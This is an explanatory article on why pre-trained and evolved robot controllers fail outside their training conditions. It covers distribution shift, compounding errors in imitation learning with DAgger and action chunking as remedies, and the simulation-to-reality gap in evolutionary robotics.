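# Why pre-trained and evolved robots struggle in environments unlike their training data

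## What it means for an environment to differ from the training data

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers can write one by hand or have a computer search for one, either by fitting a neural network to recorded examples or by evolving candidates with a genetic algorithm, which is modelled on natural selection. Controllers found this way often perform worse when the robot's surroundings differ from those in which they were trained or evolved. Researchers study this loss under names including distribution shift, out-of-distribution generalisation and, when a controller moves from a simulator to a physical robot, the reality gap.

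A wheeled robot with one arm might clear a kitchen table and carry the plates to the dishwasher. Many times a second, its controller receives camera images, joint angles and wheel speeds, and returns new speeds for the arm and wheels. Machine-learning researchers call such a controller a policy. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a probability distribution over the robot's next action, given a description of the task and everything the robot has sensed and done so far. The description may be a written instruction, as in vision-language-action models, which are pre-trained networks that turn camera images and a sentence into robot actions. Simpler controllers use only the current sensor readings.

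### Fitting a network to examples

In imitation learning, people steer the robot through the task while a computer records what the sensors registered and what the person did. A neural network then has to reproduce the person's actions from the sensor readings. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training changes them step by step so as to lower the average error over all the recordings:

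$$R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Here *x* is a sensor reading, *y* is the action the person took, *f* is the controller, and *L* measures how far the controller's output is from the person's action. *R* is the empirical risk. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik treats minimising it as one of two basic principles of learning from data.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The controller acts, a reward function scores the result, and training raises the expected total reward, which is also an average. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each training situation by a "context", a setting that fixes details such as the layout of the room or the friction of the floor. Training then maximises the mean reward over the contexts the designers sample.

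### Breeding a controller

A genetic algorithm works on a population of controllers. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes how robot researchers use one. Each controller has a genome, for example a string of bits that encodes the connection strengths of a small neural network. The genomes start out random, and so does the behaviour. Every controller runs on a real or simulated robot and receives a fitness score, which might reward fast, straight driving and penalise collisions. The algorithm selects the genomes with the highest scores, recombines them in pairs, randomly changes parts of them and tests the new generation in the same way, often for hundreds of rounds.

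*Evolving controllers for simulated car racing* used a population of 100 neural network controllers. In each generation, the algorithm replaced the less fit half with copies of the fitter half, then added a small random number to each connection strength in all but the two best networks. It ran for 100 generations without recombination.

A single trial is a poor measure of a controller's quality, because a mediocre controller may get an easy starting position. The algorithm in *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) therefore runs its ten leading candidates 30 times each and keeps the one with the highest mean score. In *Robust optimization through neuroevolution*, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2019) also deliberately vary the conditions, drawing starting positions and features of the surroundings at random from set ranges. They expose every member of a generation to the same draws and define fitness as the average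 score over these episodes. This fitness has the same form as the empirical risk above, except that it is a score to maximize rather than an error to minimize.

### What an average leaves out

A controller could drop every plate in a kitchen that appears in none of its training recordings or trials, and its training score would be the same. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that the training objective does not constrain how a network fitted to examples behaves outside the training distribution, which is the range of situations the examples came from and how often each occurs. Many different networks fit the data equally well but behave differently elsewhere. In their image-recognition example, birds mostly appear in nature and cars in cities, so a network can label nearly every picture correctly from the background alone, and nothing in the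 data favours a network that uses the animal's shape. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, describe a robot arm that identifies cooking items by the kitchen behind them and fails to identify a pan left on a sofa.

Testing on held-out data from the same kitchens does not expose the problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports cases from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics in which several models produced by the same training procedure scored equally well on held-out data but behaved very differently in use.

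Evolution can even remove an ability that is no longer useful. Floreano and Keller describe an experiment in which simulated predator robots evolved to chase prey robots around a walled arena. After some generations, the predators caught the prey so quickly that they almost never reached a wall. Being clumsy near walls then hardly affected their fitness, and they lost the ability to detect and avoid them.

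Pagliuca and Nolfi list alternatives to maximising average fitness, such as maximising fitness in the worst condition or reducing its variation between conditions. These objectives give more weight to rare and difficult cases, but only to those within the range the experimenter chose to sample.

A controller will not necessarily fail in a new place. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which Pagliuca and Nolfi count among the reasons for using them, so a controller will often act sensibly in a kitchen that resembles its training kitchens. The objective does not guarantee this, and how similar the new kitchen must be has to be determined by experiment.

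### Changes in the inputs, the dynamics and the goal

Sinha and colleagues define a distribution shift as a difference between the probability distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data a model encounters in use. The two distributions can differ in how often things appear as well as in which things appear. For example, a robot that saw glass tables in one kitchen out of a thousand during training faces a shift in a home where every table is glass. Sinha and colleagues also point out that a model can fail on a rare input without any shift, because its finite training data contained too few examples of that input.

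Suppose that the table-clearing robot learned from recordings made in daylight, on dry floors, in homes where every plate had to go.

When someone switches on a yellow lamp, the robot's camera image changes, but the plates are in the same place and the correct movements are the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the right response to each input stays the same. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) classifies a change in lighting as purely visual.

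Next, suppose someone spills oil on the floor. The wheels slip, and a command that used to stop the robot at the table's edge now carries it into the table. The oil has changed the dynamics, the rule by which an action leads from one state of the world to the next. Gao and colleagues list surface friction as a hidden change, one that alters the behaviour required without appearing in the camera image. Sinha and colleagues describe a gradual change in which a delivery drone's motors wear out until its learned model of its own flight becomes dangerously inaccurate.

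On another day, a guest has left the table briefly and the robot should leave one plate where it is. The light and floor are the same as in training, but the right action is different. If the instruction is "clear everything except the blue plate", the new goal is part of the input, and a controller that understands language well could follow it. If no instruction, gesture or half-eaten meal shows that the plate should stay, the controller gets the same input as on a day when the plate had to go, and no amount of training can make it respond correctly to both. This is why, as Kirk and colleagues note, a policy often needs some indication of the goal when the reward varies between situations.

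In practice, moving to a new place combines these changes. In Kirk and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, a new city changes the starting situations, weather and time of day change what the cameras register, the road surface changes the dynamics, and the destination changes the reward. An unfamiliar kitchen can bring different lamps, flooring and house rules at once, so a failure there isn't enough to identify which change caused it.

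### Generalisation, adaptation and "zero-shot"

A controller generalises if it performs well, without further change, in situations that were not in its training, and it adapts if its behaviour changes in response to experience after training. Sinha and colleagues similarly distinguish methods that use only the training data from methods that also use some data from the new setting, such as data from a few trial flights before a drone service opens in another country. Pagliuca and Nolfi observe that a controller has to work immediately when its surroundings change too fast for such an adjustment.

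Engineers often freeze a network's parameters when training ends. The robot still reacts to what it senses, because the network's output depends on its input. If someone pushes a plate to the left, the image changes and the arm reaches to the left. A controller with memory can also use earlier readings. If the wheels slip in the first metre, the network can retain that information and brake earlier for the rest of the trip, provided that training included floors of varying friction and so rewarded this response. Kirk and colleagues count this as adaptation within a single episode, although no parameter changes.

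*From Crystallized Adaptivity to Fluid Adaptivity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schilling, Ritter and Ohl, 2019) distinguishes crystallized adaptivity, the slow learning that produces a skill, from fluid adaptivity, the quick adjustment of that skill when something unexpected happens during its use.

Reports of robot experiments usually express generalisation with the word "zero-shot". In Kirk and colleagues' definition, the test environments differ from the training environments and the controller gets no additional training in them and no data from them. Authors apply the word to very different kinds of novelty, though:

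- In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) the environments are new, and the researchers do no further fine-tuning. In the main tests they supply the correct contact prompts by hand, which takes one part of the problem away.
- In *RDT2* (2026) the novelty includes more than 100 unseen household objects, which two types of robot arm handle across three environments.
- *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025) changes the robot. The researchers fine-tuned controllers on 1,000 simulated demonstrations with one make of arm, then swapped in another make that their own model had never encountered. Their method kept a high success rate, while controllers that encoded the arm's motion in other ways failed completely.
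- In *EgoZero* (2025) the training data are recordings from smart glasses worn by people, and the robot itself is what is new. Some tests add a new object as well, such as a different oven.
- In *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) every robot and every task appears in training, and only the tested pairing of robot and task is missing.

The last of these resembles what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which each feature has a value familiar from training but the combination is new. They distinguish this from extrapolation, in which at least one feature lies outside the training range. Zero-shot success with new cups is little evidence that a robot can cope with oil on the floor.

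### What unfamiliar cases do to the overall score

Suppose the robot clears the table in 95% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, its overall success rate is 0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.30 × *u*, which simplifies to 0.95 − 0.65*u*.

| Unfamiliar share | Overall success | Failures in 10,000 attempts | Failures in unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.35% | 565 | 70 |
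| 5% | 91.75% | 825 | 350 |
| 10% | 88.5% | 1,150 | 700 |
| 25% | 78.75% | 2,125 | 1,750 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 3,750 | 3,500 |

The controller is the same in every row. When unfamiliar cases make up 1% of attempts, the success rate falls by about two-thirds of a percentage point, too little to notice in a test of a few hundred attempts. At 10%, failures more than double from the 500 that familiar cases alone would produce, and most of them occur in unfamiliar cases. The formula also shows that training puts little pressure on the controller to handle rare cases. If they make up 1% of the sample, raising the success rate on them from 30% to 95% improves the average by only 0.65 percentage points.

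Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is performance in training conditions minus performance in test conditions. For this robot the gap is 65 points on a test made up entirely of unfamiliar cases and 32.5 points on an even mixture, so the figure means little without a description of the test. A controller that fails everywhere has a gap of zero, so Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by their test performance, with the gap as a supplement.

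### The claim and the evidence that would bear on it

Schilling and colleagues wrote in 2019 that deep learning and evolutionary algorithms produce workable solutions in strictly controlled settings, but that these solutions typically do not transfer to more natural, open and changing environments. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*, a 2026 position paper, raises a similar concern, calling zero-shot generalisation the defining bottleneck that keeps autonomous robots from working outside structured factory floors.

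Saying that such systems "adapt poorly to novel environments" makes two claims, that they perform poorly when first placed in a new environment and that they improve little afterwards. A steep drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar settings would support the first claim, but only if the new setting is not simply harder. A cluttered kitchen, for example, may be too difficult for any controller. The evidence is much stronger if a person operating the same robot, or a controller trained in that kitchen, succeeds there. The second claim would gain support if the robot kept making the same mistakes after many attempts. Steady performance in homes absent from the training data would count against the first claim, and rapid recovery after deployment would count against the second.

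When Gao and colleagues tested three open vision-language-action models on a real robot arm, the models struggled with most kinds of change. However, a version of one model trained on a larger and more varied collection of robot data succeeded in 48% of tests that changed both the scene and the required motion, compared with 22% for the version trained on narrower data. The extra data brought no significant improvement on new camera angles. *The role of signal in saltatory pursuit of cryptic stationary targets* tested evolved simulated foragers from 5,400 starting positions, 4,500 of them outside the range used during evolution. The pursuit strategies mostly carried over, though only the starting position and heading varied and the simulated world stayed the same.

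*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* argues that data from many contributors lets a robot handle an unfamiliar kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen by combining skills it already has. A sceptic could reply that another kitchen is hardly novel to a controller trained in thousands of them, and that its success only confirms how closely performance follows the coverage of the training data. An experiment could test these explanations by adding training homes and measuring success in unseen ones. If diverse data teaches skills that recombine, success should keep rising even in homes that differ from every training home in some important respect, whereas if only coverage matters, it should rise only in homes similar to those in the data.

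## How a robot trained by imitation drifts away from its data, from 1989

ALVINN, the Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its small network took a 30 by 32 pixel camera image and coarse readings from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions (Pomerleau, 1989). Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures because real ones were hard to collect in enough variety. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather.

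Pomerleau later reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network could not handle sharp bends when the roads in its artificial training pictures curved less than the test road. He therefore trained new versions by imitation while a person drove the van.

A good driver keeps the van in the middle of the road, so the recordings contain no pictures taken from near the edge and no examples of steering back. Pomerleau had already warned in 1989 that a network learning from a human driver would also need examples of recovery. In the later work, his software generated them by making 14 copies of every camera image, seven shifted left and seven right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of position. The software moved nearby parts of the picture further than distant ones to keep the perspective right,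 and it corrected the steering direction in each copy for the displacement.

Training took about five minutes at four miles per hour. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including in varied weather and on parts of the road it had never encountered. Pomerleau reports no run without the shifted images, so it's unclear how much they contributed. The method also requires a formula for how the picture and the correct steering change with the vehicle's position. Simple geometry provides one for a van on a road, but shifting an image can't produce the right response to an overturned cup.

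### Small errors change the next input

A robot's mistakes affect what it senses next, whereas an image recogniser that mistakes a cat for a dog still receives the same next picture. If ALVINN steers slightly too far left, the van moves off the centre line, and the next image shows the road from a position that was rarer in training. The network is likely to be less accurate there, so the van may move further out, to a position with even fewer training examples. The robot's own actions have then created a distribution shift, even though the road, the light and the van are the same as in training.

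Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come independently from one distribution. Imitation breaks this assumption because the controller's actions influence its later inputs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the resulting errors compound. Their upper bound on how much worse the controller performs than its demonstrator grows with the square of the task's length.

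Let a task last *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 whenever the van is off the road. The expert is the person or program that the controller imitates. In the situations the expert meets, the controller chooses a different action with an average probability of *ε* per step. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

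$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where *J* is the expected total cost, π̂ is the learned controller and π\* is the expert.

Until its first mistake, the controller does what the expert would have done, so it meets the expert's situations and the error rate *ε* applies. The chance of a mistake during the task is therefore at most *Tε*. After the first mistake, the controller may be somewhere with no training examples, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most *T*. Multiplying this maximum cost by the chance of a mistake gives *T*²*ε*. If each mistake affected only a single step and the controller then returned to familiar situations, the extra cost would be about *Tε*.

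If *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the chance of a mistake during the task is at most 0.1, and a mistake can spoil up to 100 steps, so the bound is 10. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the bound would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the first bound to 40 but the second only to 0.2.

Some tasks reach the bound. A controller might make all its mistakes on the first step, where it goes wrong in 10% of runs. Its error rate averaged over 100 steps is then 0.001, but if a wrong first action ruins the whole run, the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the controller instead erred at a rate of 0.001 on every step, the expected cost would be about 4.9.

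In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross and colleagues introduce a number *u*, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a vehicle drifting slowly on a wide road, *u* is small, but for a robot that has dropped a glass, it can be as large as *T*. If the controller's error rate is *ε* in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most *uTε*. In the example above, this limit is 0.1 for *u* = 1 and 0.5 for *u* = 5. To benefit from this limit, the controller needs a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself as well as in those the expert reaches.

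### DAgger

Ross and Bagnell's own remedies handed control from the expert to the learner gradually. One of them trained a separate controller for every time step, which is impractical for long tasks. Another ended with a random mixture of controllers, some worse than others. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed to obtain a single controller:

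1. The expert performs the task, and a computer records each situation with the expert's action.
2. A learning algorithm fits a controller to the recordings.
3. The controller performs the task, and the computer records the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
4. The expert supplies the correct action for each of these situations.
5. The algorithm fits a new controller to all the examples collected so far.
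6. After repeating steps 3 to 5 many times, the engineers keep the controller with the best validation result.

In early rounds, the expert can also take over at randomly chosen steps. Otherwise the first controllers, which are poor, would collect data from many situations that a better controller would never reach.

The guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one controller in the series has an expected cost of no more than

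$$J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

*ε*<sub>N</sub> is the lowest average error that any controller of the chosen type could achieve on the situations from all *N* rounds, and *O*(1) stands for an amount that does not grow with *T*. The cost therefore grows in proportion to *T*, as long as *u* and *ε*<sub>N</sub> stay small. A small *u* means the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. A small *ε*<sub>N</sub> means one controller can imitate the expert both on the normal course and off it, which a very simple network might be unable to do. The proof also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, meaning it is a bowl-shaped function with one lowest point. Linear controllers can meet this condition, but deep networks generally don't. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each round as well. With only a few, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty,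 and the number of rounds it requires grows roughly with the square of *uT*.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track where the kart can fall off at any point. A human player was the expert, and a linear controller chose the steering five times a second from a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Ordinary imitation didn't improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were very similar and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. One of the 2010 methods still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. After five rounds, DAgger's controller almost never fell, and after 15 rounds it never did.

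In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the learner had no examples of standing right against one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the learner reached these positions during training, and the planner supplied the actions for getting out of them. The best version travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,200 to 4,300.

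These gains required a lot of labelling. Twenty rounds on the kart track took about 20,000 steering labels for one course, and the human had to judge the right steering for images from driving that wasn't their own. The Mario experiment used 5,000 examples per round, or 100,000 in all, which is practical when a program does the labelling. A physical robot's early mistakes can also do real damage, such as breaking a plate, whereas the game puts a fallen kart back in the centre of the track.

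### Why continuous commands can be worse

The 2010 analysis counts a mistake whenever the controller's action differs from the expert's. This suits a game pad with four buttons, but a steering angle can take any value, so steering by 10.01 degrees when the expert steers by 10 counts as a mistake. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner's error can shrink steadily as examples accumulate while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. In that case *ε* is 1, and the bound *T*²*ε* is larger than any cost that *T* steps could produce.

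The analysis therefore has to follow the size of the errors and ask whether they grow. Control engineers call a system stable if the effects of a disturbance fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this idea:

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the states of the same robot in two runs, *u* and *u′* are the commands in those runs, *C* is a constant of at least 1, and *ρ* lies between 0 and 1. With *C* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.5, a displacement of 8 centimetres shrinks to at most 4 centimetres after one step and 2 after the next. A robot is open-loop stable if this holds when the commands are fixed in advance, and closed-loop stable if it holds when a controller reacts to the sensors.

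Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks on which imitation fails even though the robot is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. Take any learned controller that varies smoothly, responds only to the current state and contains no randomness except a fixed kind of noise. On at least one of the tasks, its error in use is at least a constant times 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling, where *T* is the number of steps. The factor 1.05<sup>*T*</sup> is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

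A simplified version in one dimension explains the growth. Let *x* be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path, and let it change according to

$$x_{t+1} = s\,a\,x_t + u_t$$

where *a* is greater than 1 and *s* is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations stay on the path, at *x* = 0, so they contain no evidence about *s*. A smooth controller responds to a small deviation roughly in proportion, with *u* = *kx*. The deviation is then multiplied at each step by *k* + *a* if *s* is +1, and by *k* − *a* if *s* is −1. No choice of *k* makes both factors smaller in size than *a*, so for one of the two signs the deviation grows at least by the factor *a* at every step. With *a* = 1.1, an error of one millimetre reaches about 12 centimetres in 50 steps. The full construction uses more dimensions, which makes it possible for the robot to be stable when left alone and still go wrong under the learned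 controller.

In simulations of the full construction, random commands did better than every learned controller, because the system settled down when nothing systematically disturbed it. Plain imitation also performed worse in use as training went on, even though its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling.

If a robot is unstable when left alone, there are tasks on which no method that learns only from the expert's runs can avoid exponential growth in error. The growth factor in this theorem is 2<sup>*T*</sup> after *T* steps, which exceeds a million after 20 steps. These worst-case results prove that such tasks exist, but clearing a table may not be one of them. They also assume that the learner doesn't know the robot's dynamics. If it did, it could reject every controller that fails to stabilise the robot.

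### Short sequences of actions

Many robot controllers now use action chunking. From one set of sensor readings, the network outputs a short sequence of commands, called a chunk, and the robot carries out several of them before the network receives new readings. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking prevents the exponential growth of errors in open-loop stable systems, even though the robot ignores its sensors while carrying out those commands.

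An example with round numbers shows how. Suppose a deviation halves at every step unless new commands disturb it. Suppose also that a deviation of size *d* can make the first command in a chunk wrong by *d*, the second by *d*/2, the third by *d*/4 and so on. After a chunk of *ℓ* commands, the original deviation has shrunk to *d*/2<sup>*ℓ*</sup>. Each wrong command has had time to fade as well, and contributes at most *d*/2<sup>*ℓ*−1</sup>. Added together, the remaining deviation is at most

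$$\frac{2\ell+1}{2^{\ell}}\,d$$

With one command per chunk, the factor is 1.5, so the deviation can grow each time the controller reacts. The factor falls to 0.875 with three commands and to about 0.07 with eight, because a longer chunk gives the robot's own stability more time to remove an error before the imperfect controller responds again.

Under their conditions, Zhang and colleagues show that the total error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's data, however long the task is. The chunk has to exceed a minimum length, which grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the system. The robot also has to execute the chunk, so the guarantee does not cover a network that predicts eight commands and carries out only the first before predicting again. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks sharply raised the success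 rate, even though the controller had complete information about the objects' positions.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the learned controller only sends target positions, which a fast inner control loop tracks. A robot that has to keep its balance may not. Long chunks also make a robot slower to react, because if a person moves the plate, the robot can't respond until the chunk ends.

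### Demonstrations with disturbances

For unstable robots, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a small random disturbance to each of the expert's commands during the demonstration, before the robot executes it. The expert sees the result and corrects for it at the next step. The recording keeps only the commands the expert intended, so the network learns the corrections and not the disturbances.

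Randomly pushing the robot during demonstrations adds the most variety in the directions where the learner's own errors would grow. The system soon damps pushes in other directions, but a push in a sensitive direction moves the robot off course, and the recordings then contain the expert's response. Some demonstrations should remain undisturbed, because constant noise can move the robot's average path away from the one the expert would normally follow.

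Zhang and colleagues conclude that, in theory, all the expert's data can be collected in one session before training, without DAgger's repeated labelling of the learner's runs. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances during data collection worked about as well as more advanced methods that return to the expert repeatedly. The proof requires smooth dynamics and an expert who keeps the robot stable despite the disturbances. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly conclude that when expert data are already well spread out around the usual course, plain imitation avoids exponential growth in error, even if the robot is unstable when left alone. Pomerleau's shifted images also placed examples on both sides of the driver's path, though he calculated the corrections instead of recording them.

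### Drift when the surroundings change too

All these guarantees compare the learner with the expert in the same environment. Simchowitz and colleagues, for example, assume that the robot runs under the dynamics that produced the demonstrations. The DAgger kart learned and raced on a single track, so its perfect record doesn't show how it would perform on other tracks. The Mario stages varied from run to run, but they came from one generator at one level of difficulty.

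A change in the surroundings can make drift worse. If a new lamp raises the error rate *ε* from 0.001 to 0.005, the worst-case extra cost over 100 steps rises from 10 to 50. A change in the dynamics can also make the recovery examples wrong. The steering correction that brings a van back to the centre of a dry road may make it skid on ice. A robot executing a chunk of commands doesn't react until the chunk is over.

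*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) tested training on failures and near-misses with a real robot arm under familiar and changed conditions. The researchers further trained two openly available vision-language-action models, π0 and π0.5, on 50 real demonstrations per task together with simulated ones. They then ran the controllers in 128 parallel copies of a simulated workspace and used the simulator's record of the gripper and objects to identify which stage each attempt had reached. If the arm grasped a block but dropped it on the way, the attempt kept partial credit for the grasp and received none for the stage where it failed. Further training made the actions from successful stages more likely and those from the failed stage less likely. All of this training took place before deployment, unlike methods in which robots learn during use.

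The real tasks were placing a block on a coaster, sweeping a cube into a dustpan and inserting a connector with about three millimetres of clearance. Under familiar conditions, the π0.5 version succeeded in 84.4% of 90 attempts and the π0 version in 78.9%. Other versions were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that also used simulated attempts but learned only from whether each one succeeded. The π0.5 version succeeded three more times than its PPO counterpart and the π0 version once more, differences that chance could easily explain.

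Chen and colleagues then changed the tablecloth and background, dimmed the light and made it come from one side, and varied the positions of the objects. The success rates fell to 72.2% for π0.5 and 71.1% for π0, so practice with near-misses had not removed the effect of the new conditions. The lead over PPO grew to 4.4 and 5.6 points, still only four and five attempts. Because the conditions all changed together, the totals don't show whether an attempt failed because the model misread the image or because it reached an unfamiliar position and couldn't recover.

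## Controllers evolved by genetic algorithms, from 1992

Imitation learning requires a demonstrator who can already do the task. In the early 1990s, several research groups hoped that genetic algorithms could produce robot controllers without a demonstrator and with much less engineering. Engineers usually divide a complicated machine into parts that interact as little as possible to make it manageable, but not every control problem can be divided this way. A genetic algorithm doesn't require this division because it evaluates the behaviour of the complete controller.

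*Evolution of a Mobile Robot's Neurocontroller on the Grasping Task* (Lucidarme, 2008) describes an early experiment of this kind, which Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada ran on a physical robot in 1994. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared proximity sensors, to evolve a neural network that would avoid obstacles. Each generation of 80 controllers took 39 minutes, or about half a minute per controller. After 50 generations, or 32 hours, the best behaviour was close to optimal. The Khepera has six sensors on one side and two on the other, and the evolved controllers drove with the six facing forward.

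Harder tasks need many more trials. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) says a typical run takes hundreds of thousands of fitness assessments. At half a minute each, 200,000 assessments would occupy one robot for almost ten weeks. Simulation is much faster, but Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, warned in 1992 that programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate.

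### Noise and the reality gap

In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how far that warning held for the Khepera. They built a simulator from equations fitted to measurements of the robot's sensors and motors. Each genome had 30 slots, and each slot either defined one neuron, with its threshold and connections, or stayed empty. Typical networks used 10 to 12 slots, so the algorithm could add or remove neurons without disrupting the rest of the network.

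For obstacle avoidance, the fitness score was

$$F = V\,(1-\sqrt{D})$$

where *V* adds up the wheel speeds during the trial and *D* is the size of the summed difference between the two wheels' speeds, both scaled to a standard range. A robot that turns left as often as right keeps *D* near zero, while one that circles in one direction makes it large. The formula has no separate penalty for coming close to obstacles. The arena was a 50-centimetre square with four cardboard cylinders in it, so cluttered that a robot could only keep going fast and straight by avoiding them.

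The researchers evolved controllers for this task and for driving towards a desk lamp. The simulated sensors and motors had one of three levels of noise, or random error: none, the amount measured on the real robot, or double that amount. The researchers ran the algorithm five times for each task at each noise level. A run took 40 minutes to an hour and included 1,000 fitness evaluations, each the average of two 20-second trials. The researchers then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and scored each one out of 10 for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour.

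| Noise in the simulator | Match in obstacle avoidance | Match in light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

These are averages of five subjective marks, which vary a lot. The double-noise light seekers, for example, scored between 2 and 7. Still, measured noise gave the best match in both tasks, and every controller behaved at least somewhat like its simulated version. Brooks's prediction of almost certain, complete failure was too pessimistic for the Khepera, though Jakobi and colleagues point out that this robot is probably much easier to simulate than most.

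In the noiseless simulator, one controller came to depend on the robot always turning through exactly 90 degrees, which nobody had intended. The robot circled the arena indefinitely and scored well, although its network ignored the sensors on one side. The real Khepera never turned through exactly the same angle twice, so it drifted out of the pattern and hit objects on its blind side.

The other failure came from too much noise. A light seeker evolved with double noise used two sensors, one for each wheel, placed so that both were barely lit when the robot faced the lamp. In the simulator, random errors occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold at once and drove the robot forward. This rarely happened on the real robot, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

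A genetic algorithm compares controllers only by their scores, so a trait that raises the score in every trial spreads through the population regardless of why it works. In the noiseless simulator, turns repeated exactly, and controllers could rely on this as much as on the walls. A controller that avoided relying on it therefore gained no scoring advantage.

Jakobi's 1997 method tries to stop evolved controllers from exploiting quirks of the simulator. The experimenter models only the features that the robot needs for its task, and varies everything else so much from trial to trial that no successful controller can depend on it. Domain randomisation later applied a similar idea on a far larger scale. The kind of noise matters as well as the amount. Simulators usually gave each sensor independent errors, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found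 that errors in some groups of real sensors are correlated, and that simulating this correlation improved transfer to the robot.

### Selection as overfitting

A model overfits when it fits accidental features of its training examples along with the pattern that would hold elsewhere. An evolved controller can do the same with its simulator. Suppose a controller's simulated score is

$$s = r + e$$

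where *r* is how well it would do on the real robot and *e* is the amount by which the simulator flatters it. Choosing the highest *s* favours controllers with a high *r*, but also those with a high *e*.

The effect can be large even when the simulator is right on average. Suppose a computer generates 1,000 random controllers, and *r* and *e* vary independently along bell curves of the same width. The best simulated score will typically be about 4.6 standard deviations of *r* above the average. Half of that is *e*, so the winner's real performance is only about 2.3 above. If the errors vary half as much as real performance, the winner scores about 3.6 in simulation and 2.9 in reality. Unlike this random search, a genetic algorithm builds on earlier winners, so it can accumulate simulator errors as well as real improvements.

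Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, start from the same diagnosis: the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit phenomena that the simulator models badly. They therefore treat transferability as a second objective alongside fitness:

1. The algorithm evolves controllers in simulation.
2. From time to time, the researchers run one of them on the physical robot and measure how much its behaviour differs from the simulated version.
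3. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the difference for controllers that have not run on the robot.
4. Selection keeps controllers for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on the other.

In *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), Mouret, Koos and Doncieux describe this as making the optimisation algorithm aware of the simulator's limits. A gait that covers two metres in simulation by relying on an unrealistic bounce can then rank below one that covers 1.5 metres and behaves the same on the floor. Koos and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and on a four-legged walking robot. In both cases they found effective controllers that transferred well, using about ten experiments on the physical robot, compared with the thousands of trials in Floreano and Mondada's run. However, the experiments measure agreement with the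 simulator under particular conditions, so a gait that transfers well to a laboratory floor could still fail on carpet.

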